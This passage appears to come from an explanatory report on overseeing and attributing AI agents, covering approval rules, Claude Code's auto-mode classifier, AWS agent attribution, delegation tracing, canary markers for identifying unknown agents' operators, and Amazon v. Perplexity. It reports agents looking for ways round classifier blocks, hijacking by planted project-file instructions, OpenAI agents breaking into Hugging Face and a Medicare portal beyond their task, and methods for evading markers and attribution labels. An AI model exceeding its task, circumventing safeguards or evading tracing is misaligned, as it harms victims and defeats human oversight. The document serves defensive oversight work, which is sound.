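| Nobody can undo the action | Deleting a production database | Sending a bank transfer | A reversible change that does damage before anyone notices |
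| A lot is at stake | Granting administrator access | Paying more than $5,000 | Many small payments |
| The action is new | Uploading files to an unknown server | Paying an account for the first time | Misuse of a familiar account |
| The action departs from the task | Deleting shared branches when the user meant local ones | Paying an invoice Dana didn't mention | A harmful action that fits the request |
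| The agent is unsure | Several jobs match "cancel my job" | Two invoices have the same number | A confident mistake, or a hijacked agent |

Asking permission only before irreversible actions works well in software. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a developer whose agent took 200 actions a day would get one or two prompts a day. But nearly every payment Dana's agent makes is hard to reverse, so under the same rule she would get a prompt for almost every payment. She would need to combine the rule with a threshold for the amount or a check for new accounts.

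Software can check an amount or an account's history exactly, but deciding whether an action departs from the task requires interpretation. Auto mode is deliberately strict and treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

Some evidence supports relying on an agent's own uncertainty to decide when it should ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may still ask at the wrong moments. Its auto mode also encourages it to keep working without asking clarifying questions. An agent's questions can prevent misunderstandings, but they can't serve as a security control because a hijacked agent can skip them.

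Many organisations say they already divide work by risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January survey with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. In 53% of organisations, agents handled low-risk tasks autonomously and people reviewed higher-risk actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions.

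When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of survey respondents require human approval, 24% log the action and only 11% block it automatically. The 11% figure is surprising because a clear breach of fixed permissions is the easiest case to block without asking anyone. The survey doesn't measure whether reviewers catch harmful actions. Some agents were probably escaping review, since 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year.

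### Fewer approvals, or errors nobody sees

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. South makes a similar point about the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. South suggests letting routine actions through and using CIBA to ask a person about anomalous ones.

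In the earlier example, the developer's agent requests 2,000 actions over ten days, one of them harmful. If the March error rates applied, the classifier would block about eight harmless actions and have an 83% chance of blocking the harmful one. Someone who reviewed only the blocked actions could spend more than half an hour on each without exceeding the time the developer now spends clicking through prompts.

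The objection is that this person would never see the remaining 17%. Manual approval at least puts a harmful command in front of someone before it runs. In auto mode, a wrongly allowed command runs without a prompt and doesn't appear in the list of blocked actions that Claude Code keeps for the user. The classifier's errors may also be less varied than human ones. If an attacker finds a request that the classifier reliably misjudges, that request may work against every company that uses the same classifier.

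This objection is hard to sustain for routine commands, because people in the tester study approved dangerous prompts 86% of the time, so the prompts offer little protection. The objection is stronger for a rare, serious action that a person has time to examine. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode respects rules that always require a prompt, so a developer can use one to keep human review of production deployments.

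Companies can also look for the classifier's mistakes, but random checks would be slow. If one action in 2,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 17% of those, only about one action in 12,000 would be both harmful and missed. Planting known dangerous commands in a test environment, as Anthropic's vendor did, would reveal many more mistakes for the same effort.

If a harmful action does get through, an investigator will need to know whether a rule, a classifier or a person allowed it.

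## How AWS logs can separate an engineer from the engineer's agent

Suppose a company stores its files on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and one of its storage containers, or buckets, disappears. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, shows that the bucket was deleted with an engineer's credentials at 11:22. The engineer and a coding agent on the engineer's laptop were both running commands with those credentials at the time, so the log entry would be the same whichever of them deleted the bucket.

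This is impersonation, although nobody chose it. The agent simply runs on the laptop and uses the credentials it finds there. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 68% said their organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Shared service accounts were in use for agents at 43% of organisations, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36% gave agents dedicated identities and 12% were unsure how their agents were represented. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

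Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 43% and 31% figures are probably more reliable than the 68%, because they describe specific arrangements rather than a general impression. Under either arrangement, someone who has only the log can't identify the agent. This is a problem for the 39% of organisations that reported relying on logging and later monitoring to control sensitive agent actions.

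### Adding the agent to CloudTrail

Companies usually attach AWS permissions to a role, which many people and programs can each use for a session. A log that contains only the role doesn't identify who or what used it. AWS (2021) dealt with this by adding an attribute called source identity, which records the user or application using a role and stays with the session even if the user switches to another role.

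Trusted identity propagation passes an employee's corporate identity to AWS services, which can use it to decide what to allow as well as what to log, according to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview*. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* explains that in the feature's earlier form, CloudTrail recorded the employee's ID in an element called `OnBehalfOf`.

Neither feature would help with the missing bucket, because both would correctly identify the engineer. But in late November 2026, AWS extended trusted identity propagation so that a company's own identity provider can add details to CloudTrail. Steele (2026) uses this in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* to record which agent on a laptop made a request.

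Detecting the agent is fairly easy, because most coding agents aren't designed to conceal their presence. When one program starts another, it passes named settings called environment variables. The coding agent Amp sets one called `AMP_THREAD_ID`, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. A program that finds one of these can tell which agent started it and in which conversation.

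Convincing a remote server of the result is harder, because the agent runs on the same laptop as the program that checks for it and might tamper with that program. As a defence, Apple's macOS 27 offers App Attest, which lets an app produce a statement that a server can verify came from an unmodified copy of that app. Steele's demonstration also keeps the checking program's private key in the Secure Enclave, protected hardware inside the Mac, where no other application can use it.

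The whole process works roughly like this:

1. The engineer or the agent runs an AWS command, and AWS's command-line tool asks Steele's helper program for credentials.
2. The helper checks its environment variables. If it finds `AMP_THREAD_ID`, it concludes that Amp started the command.
3. The helper proves its own identity to the company's identity provider and reports what it found.
4. The identity provider signs a token containing the engineer's name, the agent's name and the conversation number.
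5. AWS checks the token and issues temporary credentials. When the laptop uses them, the agent's details appear in CloudTrail.

The helper also encrypts any credentials it saves, using another key in the Secure Enclave. It ties the encryption to the role and to the result of the agent check, so credentials saved for the engineer should not decrypt when the helper detects an agent.

### Reading the record

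Steele published the log entry from a test on his own laptop. Much shortened, it looks like this:

```
role session:      agent-creds-demo/aidan@amp
mfaAuthenticated:  false
onBehalfOf
  subject:         aidan
  subjectType:     user
  issuer:          (Steele's identity provider)
transactionContext
  agent:           amp
  agent_session:   T-01a23088-...
  device_serial:   (the laptop's serial number)
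  agent_evidence:  env
eventName:         GetCallerIdentity
userAgent:         aws-cli/2.42.7
```

`eventName` records the request, here a harmless one that asks AWS whose credentials these are. The role session shows which role supplied the permissions. `onBehalfOf` identifies the person and the identity provider that confirmed his identity, while `transactionContext` contains the details that the identity provider added. The entry therefore records the person and the agent separately, much as `sub` and `act` do in a token. An investigator can use the number in `agent_session` to trace a deleted bucket to one conversation with one agent.

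The other fields are less helpful. `userAgent` identifies AWS's command-line tool, which the engineer and the agent both use. `mfaAuthenticated` is false, so the entry has no evidence that Steele gave a second proof of identity for this session.

AWS can confirm the request and the identity provider's signature, but it cannot check that the agent was Amp. App Attest proves which program sent the report, but that program's finding depends on an environment variable. Steele includes this basis in the record, where the value `env` in `agent_evidence` refers to the environment.

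### Allowing the engineer and refusing the agent

AWS can also use these details to decide whether to allow a request. Steele points out that a policy could let a role read files in a bucket when a person makes the request, but refuse when an agent makes it for that person. In plain terms, rather than AWS's policy language:

```
allow   engineers to read customer-exports
refuse  engineers to read customer-exports if the session has an agent
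```

This fits the advice of AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports his view that an agent should have no more permissions than the employee it works for, and should have fewer for many jobs.

Steele describes the detection as "best-effort" and acknowledges that an uncooperative agent could avoid it. He regards engineers' laptops as only partly trustworthy and built the tool to improve operations rather than to lock anything down. (AI wrote all the code, and Steele had not reviewed it closely, so a company should treat it as a demonstration.)

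This weakness matters more when the labels are used to refuse requests than when they are only logged. An agent has nothing to gain by avoiding a label that has no consequences. If the label blocks its task, the agent may look for a way around the block, as Claude Code often does when its classifier stops a command. A hijacked agent has even more reason to do so. The labels may therefore be least reliable when a company uses them to refuse requests, which is when it most depends on them.

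A missing label is weak evidence too. It could mean that the engineer typed the command, that the helper failed to detect an agent, or that the request never went through the helper. An engineer could also make a manual command look like the agent's and later blame the agent.

For a sensitive bucket, the company could instead require evidence that a person is present. Steele suggests the helper could use Touch ID, the Mac's fingerprint reader, before issuing credentials for sensitive roles. But as with approvals on a phone, a fingerprint alone wouldn't show that the person chose to delete the bucket.

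### Agents that run in the cloud

The evidence is better when an agent runs on AWS's own servers, because the service that runs the agent can confirm its identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview in which AWS gives separate identities to agents that share a role, based on evidence from that service. Companies can use these identities in access policies and find them in CloudTrail. The agents can also use credentials in the SPIFFE format to sign in to outside services.

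The preview supports two AWS services, Elastic Kubernetes Service and Bedrock AgentCore, so it would not identify an agent on an engineer's laptop. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS plans to give every agent and subagent a verifiable identity through AWS IAM for Agents, which Garman announced at the company's re:Invent conference.

Large companies also have agents on other clouds and in other vendors' software. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that companies need to govern all their agents together, and that the industry has not fully solved how to do this. She also advises customers to get independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls.

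### Rebuilding a chain of agents

Suppose the engineer asked the agent that morning to find out why storage costs had risen and to remove unused test data. The agent started subagents for both jobs, and one subagent deleted the bucket. The investigator needs to know which job that subagent was doing.

The conversation number may not be enough. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) explains that subagents can produce separate sessions and that retries can spread one job over several. A plain session number also doesn't show which session started another. Both authors work at Splunk, a log analysis company owned by Cisco.

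They give an example of five actions by one agent, close together in time:

| Action | Trace |
|---|---|
| Read document D1 | T1 |
| Search the sales channel | T2 |
| Read document D2 | T3 |
| Post a draft summary in the sales channel | T4 |
| Write a report | T5 |

A trace number links a request to the further requests it causes. Grouping these five actions by time suggests one job, grouping them by tool suggests two, and grouping them by trace suggests five. Even if the investigator knew that there were two jobs with at least one action each, there would be 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways to assign the actions to them.

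Mishra and Sharad prove the general point. Let *E* be the recorded actions, with their details and causal links, and let *R* and *R′* be two different assignments of those actions to jobs. If the log has no field that depends on the assignment, then

Log(*E*, *R*) = Log(*E*, *R′*)

and nobody can work back from the log to the right one. This is close to true by definition. (A six-action counterexample in the paper doesn't work, because its two groupings turn out to be identical, but the proof doesn't need it.) In practice an investigator would make an educated guess, so it matters how good such guesses are.

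To find out, they simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of a job's actions for jobs with parallel subtasks and 4% for jobs with many retries. The median job was split into 35 causally unconnected pieces in the first group and 55 in the second.

A method that combined traces, sessions and time windows had a median recovery rate of 100%. That rate doesn't show how well the method separates jobs, because putting all of the day's actions into one job would also recover every action. Some of the other figures appear under one method in the paper's text and another in its results table, so its detailed comparison of the methods is unreliable.

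Their solution is a gateway between the agents and their tools that records the job while the action is happening. For an investigator to rebuild the chain later, the record of each action needs to preserve:

- a delegation number, tied to an authenticated person or service
- the number of the parent delegation, if an agent passed the work on
- the identity of the agent that acted
- the action and its target, in terms that are consistent across tools
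- an explicit "unknown" if the delegation number is missing

The investigator could then search for everything under the test-data job, including the work of its subagents. The gateway has to create or check the numbers itself, because otherwise a compromised agent could file its actions under someone else's job.

In a small test, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each record, and the delay was below 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls. The gateway perfectly groups the actions that pass through it, but this follows from the design and isn't an experimental finding. It can't group actions that bypass it, and the simulation was set to send only about 80% of tool calls through it.

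### How much of the chain the log recovers

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of such records. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the recovered chains.

Suppose subagents delete ten buckets, and each full chain has four parties: the engineer, the main agent, the subagent and the AWS service. The log preserves all four for six deletions, but only the subagent and the service for the other four. Counting parties as the length of a chain,

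completeness = 6 / 10 = 60%

average depth = (6 × 4 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 3.2

For four of the deletions, the investigator can't identify the engineer or the agent that assigned the work, despite the high average of 3.2 out of 4. A company comparing products should probably ask about completeness first.

Nian and colleagues' own gateway, Aegis, has the same gap. It records the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain of delegation above them. Aegis does check each tool call before the call runs, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and it signs and links its records so that later changes are detectable. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and their evidence comes from tools they developed themselves.

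A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If a company forbids agents to delete buckets but its log doesn't distinguish agents from people, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule. Steele's `agent` field would help fix this. If the rule allowed deletions that an engineer had approved, the log would also need to record approvals.

Text can sometimes be attributed to an agent even without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the right keys can work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words). In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level score was only 21.5% to 24.5%, although the alternatives scored 4.2% at most. The method could help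 attribute an email or a report, but not an action such as deleting a bucket, which leaves no text to analyse.

### When the trace is complete but the cause is unclear

Suppose the records are complete, and they show that the engineer delegated the test-data job to the agent, which passed it to a subagent, which deleted a bucket called `backup-2025`. The chain of delegation and the deletion would look the same whether the engineer had asked for that bucket to be deleted, someone had planted a line in a project file saying that it was obsolete, or the agent had wrongly decided that nobody used it.

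Mishra and Sharad deliberately don't address whether the engineer intended an action. If injected text causes the agent to act, their system still records the action under the engineer's delegation, because the agent used that authority. The record is useful for finding everything the agent touched, but it doesn't establish what the engineer wanted.

Their system can point out actions that deserve a closer look. In one example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read channel. The system compares the kinds of tools, actions and data in use with those from early in the job:

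new activity = current activity − early activity

It flags the job if the new activity includes something serious and nobody has approved a wider scope. A planted instruction could cause such a change, but so could a vague request or an agent's poor judgement.

To find the cause, an investigator also needs to know what the agent had read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore distinguishes records of who passed authority to whom from records of where content came from and where it could go. The planted line would appear only in the second kind, even though it led the agent to use the engineer's authority.

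With both records, the investigator could see that the agent had read the project file before deleting the bucket, and that the engineer had never mentioned `backup-2025`. If the company had kept the conversation, the investigator could use the conversation number in Steele's log entry to find some of this evidence. Mishra and Sharad's gateway could not provide it, because the gateway doesn't need to inspect prompts or file contents. That protects privacy, but an investigator may need that information to explain what happened.

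Even this wouldn't prove that the planted line caused the deletion, since the agent might have deleted the bucket anyway. The investigator could repeat the job in a test environment, with and without the line. Each version would need many runs, because an agent can take different steps each time it gets the same instruction. If the agent deleted the bucket in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, the line would be the likely cause. The company would need the same model, files and instructions for this test. The result still wouldn't show who had planted the line, and the engineer could have done it.

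A company can decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes without settling any of this. In the survey that Help Net Security describes, responsibility for an agent's unintended actions fell to the security or IT team at 28% of organisations, to developers or engineers at 25%, and to the owner of the business process or product at 18%. Another 15% were unsure. Those answers don't cover an agent that an intruder brought in, because it doesn't belong to the organisation.

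## The Hugging Face intrusion and tracing an unknown agent to its operator

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had to investigate agents run by strangers. A company investigating its own agents can add fields to its logs, but it doesn't have that control over a stranger's agent.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had used more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild a timeline of the agents' actions and list the credentials they had touched. But it didn't know which language model the agents used, or even whether a company hosted that model or the attacker ran it privately.

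OpenAI was meanwhile investigating odd behaviour in its own systems. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how the two investigations met:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in one of its security tests. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
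- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. It had also come across the same third-party account, and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had driven the intrusion during an internal test.

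Hugging Face's evidence therefore did point to OpenAI, but a hostname alone is weak evidence because it may belong to another victim whose server the attacker is using. The match became convincing when both companies found the same credentials and the same third-party account in their evidence.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, at an inbox for tip-offs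 from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its systems had failed to detect the breach. A tracing method that starts with a victim's complaint could not have helped until the government knew about the breach.

Some researchers have instead tried to identify agents by their behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller attributed suspicious activity at Hugging Face in May to OpenAI's agents. An analyst at the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". OpenAI said it had already disclosed an event on the same date and had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity Wiedermann-Moeller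 flagged. The attribution looks sound, but similar behaviour is weaker evidence than a shared credential because programs with different identities can behave alike, as Canale and Soulis's behavioural twins do.

### Two halves of the evidence

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) define agent attribution as using an agent's actions to identify the operator who deployed it. They argue that the evidence usually exists but is split between two parties. The victim sees the agent's actions and the network addresses they came from. The model vendor, the company that hosts the language model, sees the calls to the model and the customer account behind each one.

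The victim can't see the account, and the vendor can't see what the agent does with the model's answers because the agent's tools run on the operator's machines. If a victim reported only that "an agent attacked us on Saturday", the vendor might have to find one session (a run of model calls) among millions.

Knowing which model an agent uses isn't enough to identify its operator, because many customers may use the same model. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that Spain's data protection agency has received its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, which used a known language model.

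Investigators can already connect the two halves using platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but expect agents to cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. The Hugging Face case was easier than most in one respect, because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator and could examine the systems its agents ran on as well as their model calls.

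### Placing a marker where the agent will read it

Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the evidence with a marker they call a canary. Their method involves five parties: the operator, the agent, the vendor, the victim and an authority that can make requests to vendors. The authority might be a police force or a platform's abuse team.

Suppose an unknown agent keeps asking a shop's support desk for refunds it isn't owed.

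1. The shop reports the agent to the authority.
2. The authority puts a random reference, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in the shop's next reply.
3. The agent passes the reply to its language model, so the reference enters the vendor's log.
4. The authority records the time *t* when the agent received the reply. It sends the reference to each participating vendor, with a time window from *t* − *δ* to *t* + *δ*. The margin *δ* allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
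5. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window. The vendor that finds the reference looks up the account linked to the session.
6. That vendor can warn the operator, suspend the account or give its details to the authority for a legal investigation.

The support desk can reach the agent easily because the agent reads its replies. If an agent moves between websites, the authority has to predict where it will go next, place a marker there and record when the agent reads it. A wrong prediction produces no match, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

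A victim may not always need to plant a marker. In principle, any long enough text that the agent has read can serve as one if no other session in the window contains it. The shop could search its own records for something distinctive it had already sent, such as an unusual order number. The Hugging Face credentials happened to serve a similar purpose, because they were distinctive strings that appeared in both companies' evidence.

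### Markers based on meaning

An exact-text marker works only if the text reaches the model unchanged. A voice agent may transcribe a reference code incorrectly, and a browsing agent may omit the code when it summarizes a page. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also have another program paraphrase everything before it reaches the vendor.

For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use properties that should survive paraphrasing, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page. Many sessions share any one property, so the authority secretly draws a combination. Let *K* be a random set of *k* properties from a list of *n*, and let *F* be the properties that the vendor's classifier finds in a session. The session matches if

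|*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

where *m* is the number of drawn properties the vendor requires.

The operator may know the whole list, but not which properties the authority drew. To escape, it would have to remove at least *n* − *m* + 1 of the drawn properties from everything the agent reads. With a list of 30, five drawn and three needed for a match, it would have to remove 28 properties to be certain of escaping. Removing 15 would give it an even chance, and removing 20 about an 81% chance, assuming each removal worked perfectly.

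Chocron and colleagues choose properties they expect the agent to need, so that removing them also harms its work. For example, a scam agent that can't tell whether a caller is frightened may be worse at manipulating that caller.

### How often the markers worked

The method was tested in three settings. The first used 200,000 synthetic conversations of twelve turns each, about 180,000 of them unmarked. The second used 10,000 web pages for marking and about 200,000 unmarked ones. In the third, an agent running a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, tried to solve 15 hacking exercises. This setting also included 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches.

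Exact-text markers worked perfectly in the conversations and the hacking exercises when nothing filtered the agent's input. Some preprocessing removed them from web pages. When a language model extracted the text, the top eight of 30 markers each survived more than 60% of the time.

The results below for meaning-based markers use five properties per marker. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the list of properties and rewrites every one it finds.

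| Setting | Found without evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (3 of 5 needed) | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages (4 of 5 needed) | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises (4 of 5 needed) | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages held up best against rewriting, probably because a page's headings, menus and text all repeat its purpose. Requiring all five properties on web pages lowered false matches to 2.0% but lowered detection to 86.3%.

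The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be too high because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text. Chocron and colleagues did not compare examples of equal length.

### Does evasion ruin the agent's work?

The hacking exercises provide the best evidence that it does. Targeted rewriting reduced the share of exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six properties per marker, and from 31% to 9% with seven. But the agent solved 46% on unmarked pages, so the markers seem to have made the exercises harder, which an operator might notice. The rewriting program used another copy of the same small model, and a better model might remove the markers with less damage.

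The evidence from conversations is weaker. Rewriting was most effective there, cutting detection to 19.2% with five properties, but the researchers did not measure its side effects in that test. With nine properties, detection fell only from 100% to 84.7%, and the rewritten messages were about twice as long and had lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers.

A scammer would need those names and numbers. But the markers in this test were writing habits, so the losses may be due more to clumsy rewriting than to any need to remove useful information. A careful rewriter might remove the habits and keep the facts. The claim that evasion prevents an agent from completing its task is therefore plausible but unproven for scams.

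An operator could also discard every message or page that contains at least *m* properties from the full list. If it used the same detector as the vendor, this would prevent every match. At stricter settings chosen to reduce false matches, it would also discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 42.7% of unmarked hacking sessions. A scammer would need to start about six times as many conversations to keep the same number. That is a lot of extra work, though perhaps bearable if an agent can start new conversations easily.

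### Searching a vendor's logs

The false-match rates become a problem at a large vendor. Suppose 100,000 sessions are active in the time window, and one of them belongs to the agent. With the settings in the table, the search would return about

100,000 × 0.015 = 1,500 innocent conversations

or 10,600 sessions if they looked like the web pages. The vendor ranks the results, but the false-match rate doesn't show how near the top the right session would be.

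Using nine properties and requiring six to match reduces false matches in conversations to 0.20%, or about 200 sessions, but detection falls to 79.0%. If the agent is still in contact, the authority could repeat the process with a new draw. If the errors were independent, requiring a match both times would leave an average of 0.4 innocent sessions and find the right one about 62% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because a long conversation with many listed properties could match several draws, but repetition would still narrow the list. The authority could also include an exact reference, which would have practically no false matches if it survived.

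Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text searches of sets of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching text the vendor had already stored as tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. A vendor can split the work among many computers and skip logs outside the time window, so exact search looks practical even for a large vendor. The researchers did not time the search for meaning-based markers, which requires running a classifier on every active session.

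### Where tracing can fail or cause harm

An operator who runs a model on its own machines leaves no vendor log to search. Chocron and colleagues argue that capable agents, including those of many criminals, still usually run on hosted models. This may change as open-weight models, which anyone can download, improve. Hugging Face used one to analyse the intrusion after safety filters on hosted models blocked its requests. Reliable tracing would give criminals another reason to switch to open-weight models.

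The method works only if the vendor still has the relevant logs. It assumes that vendors keep logs for a limited time, but doesn't specify how long. If a vendor deleted its logs after 30 days, a search in September would find no record of access to a portal in June. Searches by meaning might have to be run even sooner if they relied on data from inside the model that is stored only temporarily.

The method also assumes that the vendor searches honestly and doesn't tell the operator about the request. Neither assumption is safe when the vendor is also the operator. In July, OpenAI would have been searching for evidence against itself. It informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but took about four weeks to notify Australia after documenting that incident. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.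 When a vendor reports no match, the authority can't easily tell whether the agent used another vendor, the marker didn't survive, or the vendor searched badly.

Someone could also misuse the system to identify an operator who has done nothing wrong. For example, a retailer that disliked price-comparison agents could place markers on its pages and ask vendors who ran them. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep records for audit. Vendors would still have to decide what counts as legitimate, and they might decide differently for a company than for a court.

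Even a genuine request can point to the wrong account. If the refund agent reposts the marked reply on a forum, other agents may read it and pass it to their own models. A narrow time window reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations. The vendor's software still examines them, and its staff might have to review many of the 1,500 false matches to find one agent. Vendors already run similar classifiers for safety, but using them to identify customers for outside parties is a further intrusion. It seems easier to justify for a serious attack than for unwanted refund requests.

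### From an account to a person

A correct match shows that the marked text reached a model through a particular account. But the account holder may have used a false name, or a thief may have used a customer's API key. Even if the account holder deployed the agent, someone else may have hijacked it with instructions on a web page. The agent may also have gone beyond its task with no attacker involved, as OpenAI says its agents did in the Hugging Face and Australian incidents.

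In a large organisation, the account may cover many agents and employees. Infosecurity Magazine cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A marker read by one of them would lead to one session, and OpenAI would then need its internal logs to find the other agents and the people who had started the test. Finding them would not settle which person or organisation is legally responsible.

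### Identifying agents in advance

If an agent carried a signed identifier, much of this search could be unnecessary. Biometric Update describes a proposal from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation for a verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI). A chain of signatures would connect the agent to a verified person within a verified organisation and show the limits of the agent's authority. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wants every action to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority.

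With such an identifier, a victim could contact the operator without asking every vendor to search its logs. It would also work for agents that run their own models. But the identifier only helps if the agent presents it. A malicious operator could omit it or use a stolen one, and an agent that has escaped its operator's controls may also have escaped the software that attaches the identifier.

A service could refuse agents without identifiers. This is reasonable for a bank, which already has to know its customers. It is harder for a public statistics portal, which would have to distinguish agents from anonymous human visitors or ask everyone for identification.

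Identifiers also raise Flanagan's privacy concern, because they reveal something about the operator on every visit, including the many harmless ones. Tracing after an incident avoids this routine disclosure and doesn't require operators to register in advance, but it depends on vendors keeping logs that can reveal much more than an identifier does.

Identifiers and tracing suit different operators. If a programming error makes a price-monitoring agent flood a website with requests, the agent's operator has little reason to hide, and an identifier would let the website contact them quickly. Tracing is more useful when the operator has left the identifier off, provided the agent still relies on a vendor willing to search.

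## Amazon v. Perplexity and whose access it is in law

When Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent in November 2025, it already knew whose agent it was. It had asked Perplexity to label the agent, and Perplexity had refused. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the resulting decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may lawfully access online platforms. The ruling depended on who, in law, visits a website when an agent acts for a user.

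### How Comet shops in a customer's account

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose Dana asks it to find running shoes on Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the process as the appeals court understood it:

1. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
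2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for the next step, such as opening a particular product.
4. Comet carries out that step on Dana's computer, which sends Amazon another request.

Dana has to sign in to Amazon herself. PPC Land, quoting Perplexity's appeal brief, reports that the Assistant cannot log in on its own and needs separate manual authorization before it buys anything.

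Amazon therefore sees Dana's account and Dana's browser, much as a bank does when an agent impersonates her. The user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the browser, could reveal the agent. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it identify its agents. Some resemblance is normal because both browsers use the same open-source code, Chromium. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

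### An injunction that never took effect

Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The order would have barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected.

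Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures had used passwords that Facebook's users gave it voluntarily. The court held that Facebook could still withdraw permission, and that Power Ventures' continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized. On that reasoning, Dana's consent to the Assistant would not help Perplexity once Amazon had refused permission.

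Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), it never took effect.

### Why the court chose the user

To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

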